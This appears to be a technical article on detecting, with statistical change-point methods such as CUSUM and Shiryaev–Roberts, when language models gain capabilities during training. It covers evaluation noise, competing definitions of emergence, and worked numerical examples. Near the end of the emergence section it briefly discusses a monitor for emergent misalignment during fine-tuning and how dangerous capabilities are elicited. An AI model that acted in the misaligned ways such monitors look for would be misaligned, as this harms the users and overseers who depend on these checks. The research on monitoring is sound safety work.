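# Change-point detection for the emergence of capabilities during training, with controlled error rates

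## Training checkpoints, test scores and their noise

Developers train a large language model by adjusting its parameters in many small updates, called training steps. The training program periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, which developers can load and test while the run continues. Testing checkpoints at intervals produces a series of results. Developers usually want to know from these results whether the model has just gained a certain capability, such as long multiplication or finding a flaw in a program. If it has, they want to know at which step, and if it hasn't, when it will. Change-point detection, the branch of statistics that looks for moments when a stream of data begins to behave differently, has methods for questions of this form. Engineers already use them to control quality in factories and to spot network intrusions. How much these methods help with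 a training run depends first on how much the test results vary when the model's capabilities are not changing.

### The change-point model and its uses

The number under watch need not be a test score. A monitored signal is any number that a developer measures at successive checkpoints, and it may equally be the training loss (the model's average prediction error) or some statistic of the parameters. Write $X_t$ for its value at checkpoint $t$. In the basic model these values follow one probability distribution, $F_0$, up to an unknown time $\tau$, and a different one, $F_1$, from then on:

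$X_t \sim F_0$ for $t < \tau$, and $X_t \sim F_1$ for $t \ge \tau$.

The time $\tau$ is the change point. On a multiple-choice test with four options, $F_0$ might be the distribution of scores around 25% that guessing produces, and $F_1$ a distribution around some higher level. Real capabilities may emerge more gradually, and researchers dispute how often the jump is genuine, but the model gives us a precise way to ask whether and when a capability emerged.

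The change can be far too small to see. The review *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example in which the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation. Many training runs have fewer than 500 checkpoints, so a developer can hope to detect only much larger shifts.

The model supports three tasks, which differ in the data the analyst has. Online detection happens during training. At each checkpoint, the analyst applies a rule, called the detector, to the results so far to decide whether to raise an alarm. An alarm before any change is a false alarm, and the time from the change to the alarm is the detection delay. A more cautious detector gives fewer false alarms but longer delays, and the review treats this trade-off as the central problem of the field. Dating after the fact uses a finished series, or at least one that runs well past the break,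 so the analyst can compare both sides and estimate where the break most plausibly lies. Forecasting aims to predict a future emergence event, which is the first time a run meets the developer's preset criterion for having the capability. Since the score has not moved yet, the evidence has to come from earlier runs or other signals.

A series of test scores can be enough to detect a jump but too sparse to locate it precisely. A developer who tests every 5,000 steps may be certain that the score jumped, yet only be able to place the jump within a 5,000-step window.

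### Sampling error

Suppose a test has $n$ questions and a model answers a share $p$ of them correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The standard error of the score, roughly its typical distance from what the whole population would give, is then

$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

With 200 questions and 25% accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75/200} \approx 0.031$, or 3.1 percentage points. A model that guesses will score between 19% and 31% on about 95% of sets of 200 questions, so a single score of 30% is little evidence that it has learned anything. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

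Tests of advanced reasoning often have far fewer than 200 questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports on nine models that were run on mathematics tests 20 times each, with nothing changed except the random seed used to generate answers. On the smaller tests, one question was worth 2.5 to 3.3 points. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 points.

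Miller's formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but reading tests often ask many questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, so the test provides about as much information as 1,000 independent questions would.

Part of the sampling error comes from which questions happened to be chosen for the test. Another part comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time because most systems choose their words partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Asking each question several times reduces only prediction noise. In Miller's example, where the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking every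 question four times halves the variance of the score, and repetition can remove at most two-thirds of it.

### The same questions at every checkpoint

A developer who tests a run at a hundred checkpoints normally uses the same questions each time, so the error from sampling those questions is shared by every checkpoint. If the 200 questions happen to be three points easier than the population they were drawn from, the whole curve is about three points too high. As Wang points out, the fluctuations in a training curve therefore show prediction noise and none of the data noise. If the answers were deterministic and the model had stopped changing, the curve would be flat but could still be several points off.

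For spotting a change this is mostly good news, because a constant offset drops out when one subtracts one checkpoint's score from another's. Miller gives the variance of the difference between two sets of results, A and B, on shared questions as

$[\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)]/n$.

For two checkpoints that both score about 25% on the 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points if their results are unrelated, 3.1 points if the question-by-question correlation is 0.5, and 1.4 points if it is 0.9. Neighboring checkpoints of one run are very similar models, so a high correlation is likely.

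If emergence is defined by an absolute criterion, such as a score of 50%, an easy set of questions makes the estimated date too early in every run that uses it. Agreement among ten such runs would not reveal this error, because they all share it.

Wang's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, illustrates how much matching questions can help. Both runs started from the same checkpoint. An analysis that ignored the shared questions showed no meaningful gap between the runs. Matching the results question by question gave a z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) of 1.7, and also averaging each question over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. That averaging is a drawback when looking for a change point, though, because it spreads a sudden jump over five checkpoints.

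Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise across many tests. When it is, the visible jitter of a curve is a fair guide to the total error. But on CRUXEval, which tests whether models can predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, data noise was larger when models answered at a low randomness setting.

### Noise from one checkpoint to the next

Scores also fluctuate because the model keeps changing. Each training step alters the parameters slightly, and the model's answer to a question near the limit of its ability can flip between right and wrong. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied this fluctuation on 30 benchmarks in *Signal and Noise*. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models, scores on ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, spanned a range of 1.7 points. They also trained 20 models of that size to compare four ways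 of measuring noise.

| Noise measure | What varies | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Random starting values of the parameters, over 10 runs | Average each run's last checkpoints, then take the standard deviation between runs |
| Data order | Order of the training documents, over 10 runs | Same calculation |
| Whole run | Checkpoints of one run from start to finish | Average size of the change between successive checkpoints, minus the average net gain |
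| Final checkpoints | Last *n* checkpoints of one run | Standard deviation of their scores |

Noise over the final checkpoints takes the least compute to measure, since it needs only one training run and a handful of tests. It also tracks the other kinds of noise. Across benchmarks, its $R^2$ (the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for) was 0.82 with initialization noise, 0.86 with data-order noise and 0.95 with whole-run noise. The team therefore used this measure, divided by the mean score, as its definition of noise.

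A high $R^2$ across benchmarks means that a test whose scores vary a lot between a run's final checkpoints is also likely to give scores that vary a lot between runs, but the two amounts of variation need not be equal. A developer can use this correlation to choose a less noisy test, but cannot infer from one run alone how much the next run's score will differ.

The binomial formula misses much of the movement in scores between checkpoints. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, has low sampling error but high checkpoint noise. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, attributes this to models usually swinging between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. A model that switches from mostly "yes" to mostly "no" can change its score by many points at a single checkpoint without learning anything. Adding questions does not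 prevent these swings. AutoBencher, a machine-written test of some 30,000 questions, was the largest test that Heineman and colleagues used, yet it had more checkpoint noise than a 300-question sample from ARC Easy, an easier science test.

How much noise matters depends on the size of the differences one hopes to detect, so the team defined a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the largest gap between the final scores of any two models in a group trained with similar amounts of computing, divided by the group's mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its final checkpoints, again relative to the mean. For models of about 1.5 billion parameters, the ratio was 39.8 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, but only 0.91 on Minerva MATH 500, a 500-question mathematics test. A ratio below 1 means that the standard deviation over one model's last checkpoints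 was larger than the widest gap in the whole group. For models of seven billion parameters, the ratio on the mathematics test was 4.45. The ratio therefore depends on both the test and the model size, and a developer cannot assume that a value measured in a small trial run will hold for a large one.

The team built the ratio to find out when small models rank training recipes in the same order as large ones, and it predicted this fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.626). For change detection, the natural numerator would be the size of the jump that the developer wants to catch, and the denominator can stay the same. One of the team's remedies also applies to change detection. Scoring the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, instead of marking the answer right or wrong, raised the ratio on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K from 1.2 to 7.0 in one-billion-parameter models. However,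 this smoother score is a different signal and may begin to rise well before the model can produce a correct answer.

The Olmo 3 developers applied the method to their own test suite by evaluating the final 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model and 10 outside models trained with similar compute. As a result, they replaced 1,000-question samples with full test sets where they could, and dropped BoolQ. They removed CRUXEval from the coding average because it added too much noise, but still considered it a measure of a relevant and unique capability. Someone monitoring a single capability may likewise have only a noisy test for it and no replacement.

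Benchmark selection can also exclude useful tests. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a small Hindi model called LilMoo, describes a similar screening of ten benchmarks, but defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the mean score divided by its standard deviation. By that definition, a test on which a model guesses and scores a steady 25% has a high ratio. The developers also checked whether scores rose with training steps, which excludes such cases, and they kept the tests with smooth, steadily climbing curves. This is sensible for following general progress, but a search for emerging capabilities needs tests that stay flat for most of a run and then jump, and those would tend to fail the same screening.

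### Differences between runs

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In training, it fixes the initial parameter values and the order of the data, so changing only the seed gives another run of the same recipe. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Lovish Madaan and colleagues trained ten seven-billion-parameter models that differed only in seed. They argued that a new recipe should be considered better only if it beats the old one by more than the spread between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) applies the same check to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. When only the seed changed, the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report.

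van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide a much larger set of repeated runs. They added 45 training runs to 5 existing ones from the Pythia family of open models, which gave ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. Accuracy was largely consistent between seeds of the same size. On the tests that these models could do at all, they left random guessing behind near step 1,000 of 143,000, whatever their size. Their individual answers matched less well. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical answers, settled at about 0.5 between seeds, so runs with nearly equal scores differed considerably in which questions they got right.

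Two of the fifty runs were outliers, with final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Both also had sudden spikes in the training loss, and both were among the ten runs at 410 million parameters. The outlier rate at that size was therefore one in five. These runs are not enough to determine whether larger models are outliers more or less often.

Timing also varied most at the largest size. The team used parameter statistics to sort each run's checkpoints into five successive states. At 160 million parameters, every run left the initial state around step 2,000. At 410 million, the average was step 18,000, with a spread of 22,600 steps even after excluding the two outliers. The timing of a change in one run may therefore be a poor guide to its timing in another, even when the final scores agree.

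In the two failing runs, the parameter statistics deviated from their usual course long before the test scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues could not turn this into an early warning. Their prediction of final accuracy became reliable only when it used data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

### What textbook detectors take for granted

Classical detectors assume that the observations before a change are independent draws from a known distribution. Checkpoint scores are not independent, and the analyst does not know their distribution. CUSUM, the standard detection rule, is guaranteed to be optimal when the means and variances on both sides of the change are fully known, which *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013) calls the "utopian case".

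Each checkpoint starts from the parameters of the one before, so a chance rise can persist for a while. Testing every checkpoint on the same questions correlates the scores further. The level before the change may also drift, which the basic model does not allow for. In PolyPythias, accuracy fell slowly between roughly step 10,000 and step 100,000 at every size except the largest. The 2013 paper handles dependence in a standard way, by fitting a model to the series and monitoring the residuals, the part the model leaves unexplained. This works when there is a long stretch without change to fit the model on, but a run with 154 checkpoints may not have one, particularly if the capability emerges early.

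The starting distribution is no easier to obtain. On a four-option test, the developer may know that guessing averages 25%, but must estimate the spread around that average from data. Heineman and colleagues calculate how many checkpoints this takes by assuming that scores are independent and normally distributed, then check the answer on 30 real checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter model. For ARC Challenge, random samples of five checkpoints gave a standard deviation within 20% of the value for all 30 only 44% of the time. Samples of twenty did so 98% of the time, though this somewhat overstates their accuracy because each contained two-thirds of the checkpoints it was compared with. A developer who sets an alarm level after five checkpoints with no change in capability is therefore more likely than not to misestimate the noise by at least 20%, and if the estimate is too low, ordinary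 variation will set off the alarm.

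## What it means for a capability to have emerged

Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the idea of "emergent abilities" in 2022, meaning abilities that small language models lack and large ones have. Within a training run, the comparison is between earlier and later checkpoints of one model, and the developer has to decide which result counts as having the capability. This criterion determines when the capability emerged, so a poor criterion limits how useful any detector can be. An alarm at step 12,000 is late if the criterion puts emergence at step 8,000, but gives 3,000 steps of warning if it puts emergence at step 15,000.

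### Six criteria applied to one curve

By the simplest criterion, a capability has emerged when a measure of performance first crosses a fixed level. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) uses 95% test accuracy to mark grokking, in which a small network suddenly starts to get unseen examples right long after it has fitted its training examples.

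Noise can push a score above the threshold at a single checkpoint, so other researchers require the score to stay above it at consecutive checkpoints. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, dates a skill to the first step at which accuracy is at least 50% for three checkpoints in a row. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, requires two evaluations in a row. If noise alone pushed the score above the threshold at each checkpoint with an independent probability of 10%, at least one false crossing in 100 checkpoints would be almost certain, but the chance of three in a row would be only about 8%. Real checkpoints are not independent, so requiring consecutive crossings gives less protection than this.

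Some rules define emergence relative to the run itself, such as the first checkpoint that reaches half of the run's highest score, or the point where the score rises most steeply. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fit connected straight segments to the curve and take the first knot, where two segments meet, as the emergence point. An induction head is a component that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, the model predicts "B" when "A" appears again.

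*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dates emergence to the first checkpoint at which the model, given a single prompt, assigns the highest probability to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), without using a numerical threshold. The date therefore depends partly on how much probability the model assigns to the most likely wrong token.

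A hypothetical curve shows how much the results of these rules can differ. The signal is the probability, in percent, that a model assigns to the correct answer to one question, measured every 1,000 steps. It rises by 2 points per checkpoint, from 2 at step 1,000 to 20 at step 10,000. The next ten values are 28, 37, 44, 39, 43, 45, 45, 98, 46 and 46. The 98, at step 18,000, is an outlier. Until the jump, the most likely wrong answer has a probability of 15%.

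| Criterion | Date from data up to step 17,000 | Date from data up to step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is the most likely one | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| First knot of a three-segment fit | about 10,000 | between 17,000 and 18,000 |
| Half of the run's own maximum | 11,000 | 18,000 |
| Steepest rise between neighboring checkpoints | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| First crossing of 40% | 13,000 | 13,000 |
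| 40% held for three checkpoints | 15,000 | 15,000 |

Even before the outlier, the dates range from step 8,000 to step 15,000. The outlier moves three of them by at least 6,000 steps, although the model is the same afterwards.

Another problem with the half-of-maximum rule is that the final maximum isn't known until training ends. A developer who applies the rule to the data so far will always get an emergence step, since any score that has risen from near zero has already passed half of its current maximum. At step 10,000 the highest value is 20, so the rule places emergence at step 5,000, when the model gave the correct answer a probability of 10%. At step 17,000 the rule places it at step 11,000, and one checkpoint later at step 18,000. Howe had fixed a rule of this kind in advance for a set of public models, and a late outlier in one of them made it fail. Such a rule had already failed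 in Howe's grokking experiments, and Howe replaced it with absolute levels everywhere.

The knot moves because a least-squares fit penalizes large errors heavily. With only three segments, the best fit places both knots at the spike and runs a single line through the slow rise, the jump and the plateau. A six-segment fit has enough knots to follow all of these features, and its first knot returns to near step 10,000. An analyst can choose the number of segments after seeing the finished curve, but a detector running during training must use a number set in advance.

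Criteria based on absolute levels still work in this example despite the outlier. With the three-checkpoint rule, however, the developer learns only at step 17,000 that the event took place at step 15,000. The developer also has to choose a fixed level, and neither 40% nor 50% has any special meaning for most tasks. Billa describes the 50% criterion as a practical choice.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

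The dates also depend on what the curve measures. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the chance of an entirely correct answer is

$P(\text{exact match}) = p^L$.

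If token errors are independent, a per-token accuracy of 0.80 gives an exact-match score of about 0.11 on a ten-token answer, and 0.98 gives about 0.82. Going from 0.80 to 0.85 per token adds 9 percentage points to the score, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 25. A model whose per-token accuracy improves steadily will therefore seem to learn little for a long time and then a lot at once. Schaeffer and his coauthors concede that errors are not independent, but the curves they get by assuming independence look much like the published ones.

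Small tests exaggerate the effect. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, a model gets about one in 1,000 ten-token answers entirely right, so it will usually score zero on a 200-question test even though it gets half of the tokens right.

The team checked the argument on arithmetic with four models of the GPT-3 family. Exact-match accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size, but the same outputs improved smoothly when the team counted wrong digits instead. With more test questions, even the small models were better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had listed appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit. The team also deliberately produced jumps in networks that compress and reconstruct images. These networks improved smoothly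 with size, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the team counted only reconstructions with an error below a cutoff.

These experiments compare models of different sizes, but the same algebra applies to successive checkpoints. If per-token accuracy rises linearly from 0.5 to 1 over 100 checkpoints, exact match passes 50% around checkpoint 41 for two-token answers, 87 for ten-token answers and 97 for fifty-token answers. All three crossings come from the same steady improvement, but a detector designed to find sudden jumps could easily raise an alarm on the longer answers.

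### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

Schaeffer and his coauthors claimed only that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, not that language models can never have them. Several later papers describe sudden changes in continuous measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy stayed at the guessing level of about 25% until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The probability the models gave to the correct choice, a continuous measure, also began to improve below a loss threshold.

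This is good evidence that the accuracy metric was not the only cause of the turn. However, performance climbed gradually rather than jumping once the loss was below 2.2. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, was already improving before the threshold. The team replies that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance on the task.

Baherwani and colleagues report something closer to a true jump. In the Pythia models, the probability of the correct token stayed very small, then rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, so a rise that took 800 steps would look just as abrupt. Aoyama and colleagues tracked four measures of induction in one model, including the average rank of the correct token among the 50,257 in the vocabulary, which reflects partial progress. All four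 changed abruptly at about the same time, though accuracy rose slightly later than the others. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous statistics, such as average word length, and interprets them as a sign of real reorganization in the model.

A smooth measure can also be a poor measure of the skill. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) object that counting wrong digits ignores place value. For 10 + 11, the answers 22 and 11 each have one digit wrong by one, but 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. They propose calling a capability emergent only if performance improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve together, and the model has learned some underlying structure, such as a grammar, that explains the improvement. This definition suits research into why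 models learn suddenly, but it is too narrow for monitoring because a developer may care about one dangerous skill that no other task shares.

Averaging can also hide jumps. Baherwani and colleagues used single prompts partly because different examples of the same task emerged at different times. If 200 questions each jump at a different time, the average score may rise smoothly even though no single question's score did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a claimed jump against a continuous score, separate levels of difficulty and different prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the jump.

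For a developer watching a run, the dispute is mostly about which signal to use for which purpose. A program that has to run without errors is useful only when all of it is correct, so a crossing in exact match matters in practice even if every token probability rose smoothly. The continuous score may give earlier notice, but its crossing is a bad definition of emergence. In Billa's experiments, small models learned eight simple tasks such as sorting and addition. When the log-probability of the correct answer crossed its midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0% and 15%. Accuracy took 3 to 15 times as long to cross 50%. Billa therefore defined emergence by accuracy. A developer can do the same and still monitor the log-probability for signs of progress.

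### Runs that differ only in their seed

Two runs of the same recipe can differ in whether a capability emerges at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that had learned to handle longer numbers and another of runs that had not. As the models grew, the most common score jumped suddenly, while the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The two clusters remained when the team replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's largest loss on any token of the answer.

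An average over seeds can therefore be far from the score of every individual run. If 40% of runs score 90% and the others score 5%, the mean is 39%. A developer who saw only that mean might conclude that every model was partway to learning the task.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, and each time trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, one cluster of models scored near 0% and the other scored 25% or more. Negative log-likelihood, a continuous measure, was also bimodal, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). But guessing would have earned 25%, and the models near zero were failing to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the runs differed mainly in whether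 the ability to follow that format emerged. The 80 runs also started with the same weights in all the other layers, which makes this a weaker test of seed effects than 80 runs from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues looked at models after training, while Baherwani and colleagues asked when during training a capability emerges, again using ten Pythia seeds at each of five sizes. On a task that required repeating a string of text, the point in training when models learned the task varied from seed to seed, and some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models generally learned earlier.

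Their procedure tests the final checkpoint first. If the model answers correctly there, a binary search (repeatedly halving the range of steps) finds the first checkpoint with the correct answer, and they estimate the date of emergence as the midpoint between that checkpoint and the one before. The search assumes that the model never goes back to a wrong answer, which the team says held in its data. If a run gained the capability and then lost it before the end, the procedure would record that the capability never emerged.

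How much the emergence date varies between seeds depends on the setting. Howe trained 30 identically configured two-layer models on an artificial language, and all of them learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) disputes the claim that the timing is random and reports that an earlier internal change predicts the date. Both findings can be true, because the date may be predictable from measurements taken during a run even if the training recipe doesn't determine it.

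A run that ends without the capability emerging is also ambiguous. Billa's smallest model never reached 50% on two-digit multiplication. The largest didn't either, but Billa stopped training it at step 18,000 to save compute, and models of other sizes learned the task between steps 43,000 and 56,000. In both cases, it is safest to record that the capability had not emerged by the last step tested.

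### Lost capabilities

Models can lose what they have learned. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* uses the first crossing of 95% accuracy because runs fall back below that level long after grokking. A rule based only on current accuracy would misclassify these late checkpoints as coming before the change. In Howe's tests of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, a score for induction heads fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

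If a model later loses a capability, the time of emergence stays the same, because emergence is defined as the first crossing of the threshold. A developer should record separately whether the model has the capability now. Testing only the finished model would miss a capability that was gained and then lost, even though anyone with the right intermediate checkpoint could still use it.

### Latent capabilities

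A model may also be closer to a capability than its answers suggest. Billa trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe could identify the correct answer at checkpoints where the model could not yet give it, though it may have learned part of the task itself, since it was trained on examples with known answers. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the checkpoint before. This recovered most of the missing performance, which suggests that the earlier model mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

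Neither experiment shows that an ordinary user could have drawn the capability out with a better prompt, but prompts do affect what a test finds. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) recounts the argument that some apparent emergence comes from larger models making better use of examples in the prompt, and from instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions. Du and colleagues also note that pretrained models were thought unable to solve math word problems until researchers began prompting them to write out their reasoning.

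The date when a capability emerges depends on how testers elicit it, so the criterion should specify the prompt, the number of worked examples, any tools, and the amount of fine-tuning allowed. If a checkpoint fails with a bare prompt but succeeds after an hour of fine-tuning, the two methods give different dates, and both are correct for what they measure. For a dangerous capability, the more relevant date is usually the one under the strongest method that an attacker would have the resources to use.

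### Gradual rises and levels that matter

Some capabilities have no change point. On eight of the twelve test sets that Du and colleagues used, including reading comprehension and trivia, performance improved smoothly from the start of training. The basic change-point model doesn't fit such a curve. A developer can still estimate when the score crossed a chosen level, but the date will be much less certain than for a jump. If a score rises by 0.2 points per checkpoint and its standard error is 3 points, an error of that size moves the estimated crossing by 15 checkpoints, and so does raising the required level by 3 points. If the score instead jumps by 20 points between two checkpoints, most levels within that range give the same date.

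A statistical change and the crossing of a level that matters for safety are therefore different events, and either can occur without the other. In the invented curve, the probability passes 10% at step 5,000, during a steady climb, with no change in how the model is learning. The climb becomes much steeper after step 10,000, but if the danger began at 60%, only the outlier would ever cross that level. An alarm at step 11,000 would correctly detect the change but would not show whether the model would become dangerous.

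*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) studies models that begin to behave harmfully during fine-tuning. It counts a checkpoint as dangerous if its measured rate of misaligned answers exceeds a fixed level of 6%, whether the rate rose suddenly or gradually. The researchers chose 6% by comparing how accurately their monitor predicted the labels under different cutoffs. A cutoff of 5% scored slightly better on their main measure (93.6% against 93.4%), but the monitor missed fewer dangerous checkpoints at 6%. This is a sensible way to tune a monitor, but it bases the definition of danger on what the monitor can best predict. It doesn't establish how much harm a model does when 6% of its answers are misaligned, which a developer who sets a safety level has to work out before choosing a detector.

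## Detecting a change while training continues

A developer could look for an emerging capability by testing each checkpoint on its own. On a test with 200 four-option questions, a model that guesses gets 50 right on average and 61 or more right a little under 5% of the time, so a score of at least 61 would be significant at the usual 5% level. But that error rate applies to one checkpoint. As with the chance threshold crossings described earlier, false alarms become more likely with more checkpoints, and the chance of at least one in 100 independent checkpoints is about 99%. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) trace complaints about this kind of repeated testing back to the 1940s. The statistician Francis Anscombe named it "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954.

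A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but can slow detection. A guessing model reaches 71 right answers less than once in 1,000 checkpoints. If accuracy jumps to 35%, the model reaches 71 almost half the time, so the alarm comes after about two checkpoints. If accuracy rises only to 30%, the wait is about 18 checkpoints, because earlier scores in the 60s don't count toward the alarm. A rule that judges each sample separately is called a Shewhart chart, and according to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, it is the best rule for catching a change at the moment it occurs. A detector that adds up evidence across checkpoints can catch the rise to 30% in about six checkpoints without raising the false-alarm rate.

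### The likelihood ratio and CUSUM

To add up evidence, the developer needs to measure how much each result favors "the change has happened" over "it has not". The likelihood ratio does this by dividing the probability of the result after the change by its probability before. Suppose accuracy is 25% before the change and 35% after, and all answers are independent. A right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.35/0.25 = 1.4, and a wrong one has 0.65/0.75 ≈ 0.867. Ratios for independent answers multiply, so their logarithms add. The logarithms are +0.336 for a right answer and −0.143 for a wrong one, and a checkpoint with $k$ right answers scores

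$z = 0.336k - 0.143(200-k) \approx 0.480k - 28.6$.

The score is positive when a checkpoint gets at least 60 answers right. It averages about −4.6 per checkpoint before the change and +4.95 after. The average after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how easy they are to tell apart.

If the developer suspected that the change came at checkpoint $k$, the sum of the $z$ values from $k$ onward would measure the evidence for it. Since the time is unknown, the CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum") takes the largest such sum over all possible starting points. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the rule in 1954, and it needs only one line of arithmetic per checkpoint:

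$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + z_t)$, with $W_0 = 0$.

The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents long delays in detection. Without the reset, the running sum would be about −232 after 50 checkpoints of guessing, and the model would need 47 checkpoints at the new level to bring it back to zero.

With a threshold of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, the average run length, which is the expected number of checkpoints until an alarm when nothing ever changes, is at least 1,000. (The next section covers the choice of threshold.) Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give the classical lower limit on the delay. For a large required average run length $\gamma$, it is approximately

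$\ln\gamma \,/\, D(F_1 \| F_0)$,

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here that is 6.9/4.95, or 1.4 checkpoints. The actual average is about two, because the statistic moves in large steps and usually overshoots the threshold.

### Shiryaev–Roberts and Shiryaev's rule

CUSUM uses only the single most favorable starting point. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (2012) describes this as treating every possible change time as equally likely in advance. Writing $\Lambda_t = e^{z_t}$ for the likelihood ratio of checkpoint $t$, the recursion is

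$R_t = \Lambda_t\,(1 + R_{t-1})$, with $R_0 = 0$.

The 1 adds the possibility that the change happened at the current checkpoint. Because $R_t$ is a sum of ratios rather than logarithms, the matching threshold is 1,000.

Albert Shiryaev's own rule, from the early 1960s, uses Bayesian probability. The developer states in advance how likely the change is at each time, then updates the probability after each result. In the simplest version, a change that has not yet happened has the same probability $\rho$ of happening at each checkpoint. The odds $O_t$ that it has already happened follow

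$O_t = \Lambda_t\,(O_{t-1} + \rho)/(1-\rho)$, with $O_0 = 0$,

and the posterior probability is $O_t/(1+O_t)$. The detector raises an alarm when this probability passes a chosen level, such as 95%. As $\rho$ shrinks toward zero, $O_t/\rho$ approaches the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, so the two rules are closely related.

The following table applies all three rules to an invented run in which accuracy rises from 25% to 35% at checkpoint 7. The last column assumes $\rho$ = 1%.

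| Checkpoint | Right answers | $z_t$ | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | −3.68 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 47 | −6.08 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 63 | +1.59 | 1.59 | 4.93 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 49 | −5.12 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 55 | −2.24 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 51 | −4.16 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02% |
| 7 | 66 | +3.03 | 3.03 | 21.1 | 17.6% |
| 8 | 72 | +5.91 | 8.94 | 8,137 | 98.8% |

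The score of 63 at checkpoint 3 would have passed the 5% test, but it barely changes the three statistics, and the next score cancels that change. The score at checkpoint 7 is only slightly higher, and no rule raises an alarm. All three rules raise one at checkpoint 8, because two high scores in a row are much less likely to occur by chance than one.

### What each rule is optimal for

The choice of rule hardly matters when the change is this large. The rules can perform differently on smaller changes, and each is optimal for a different goal.

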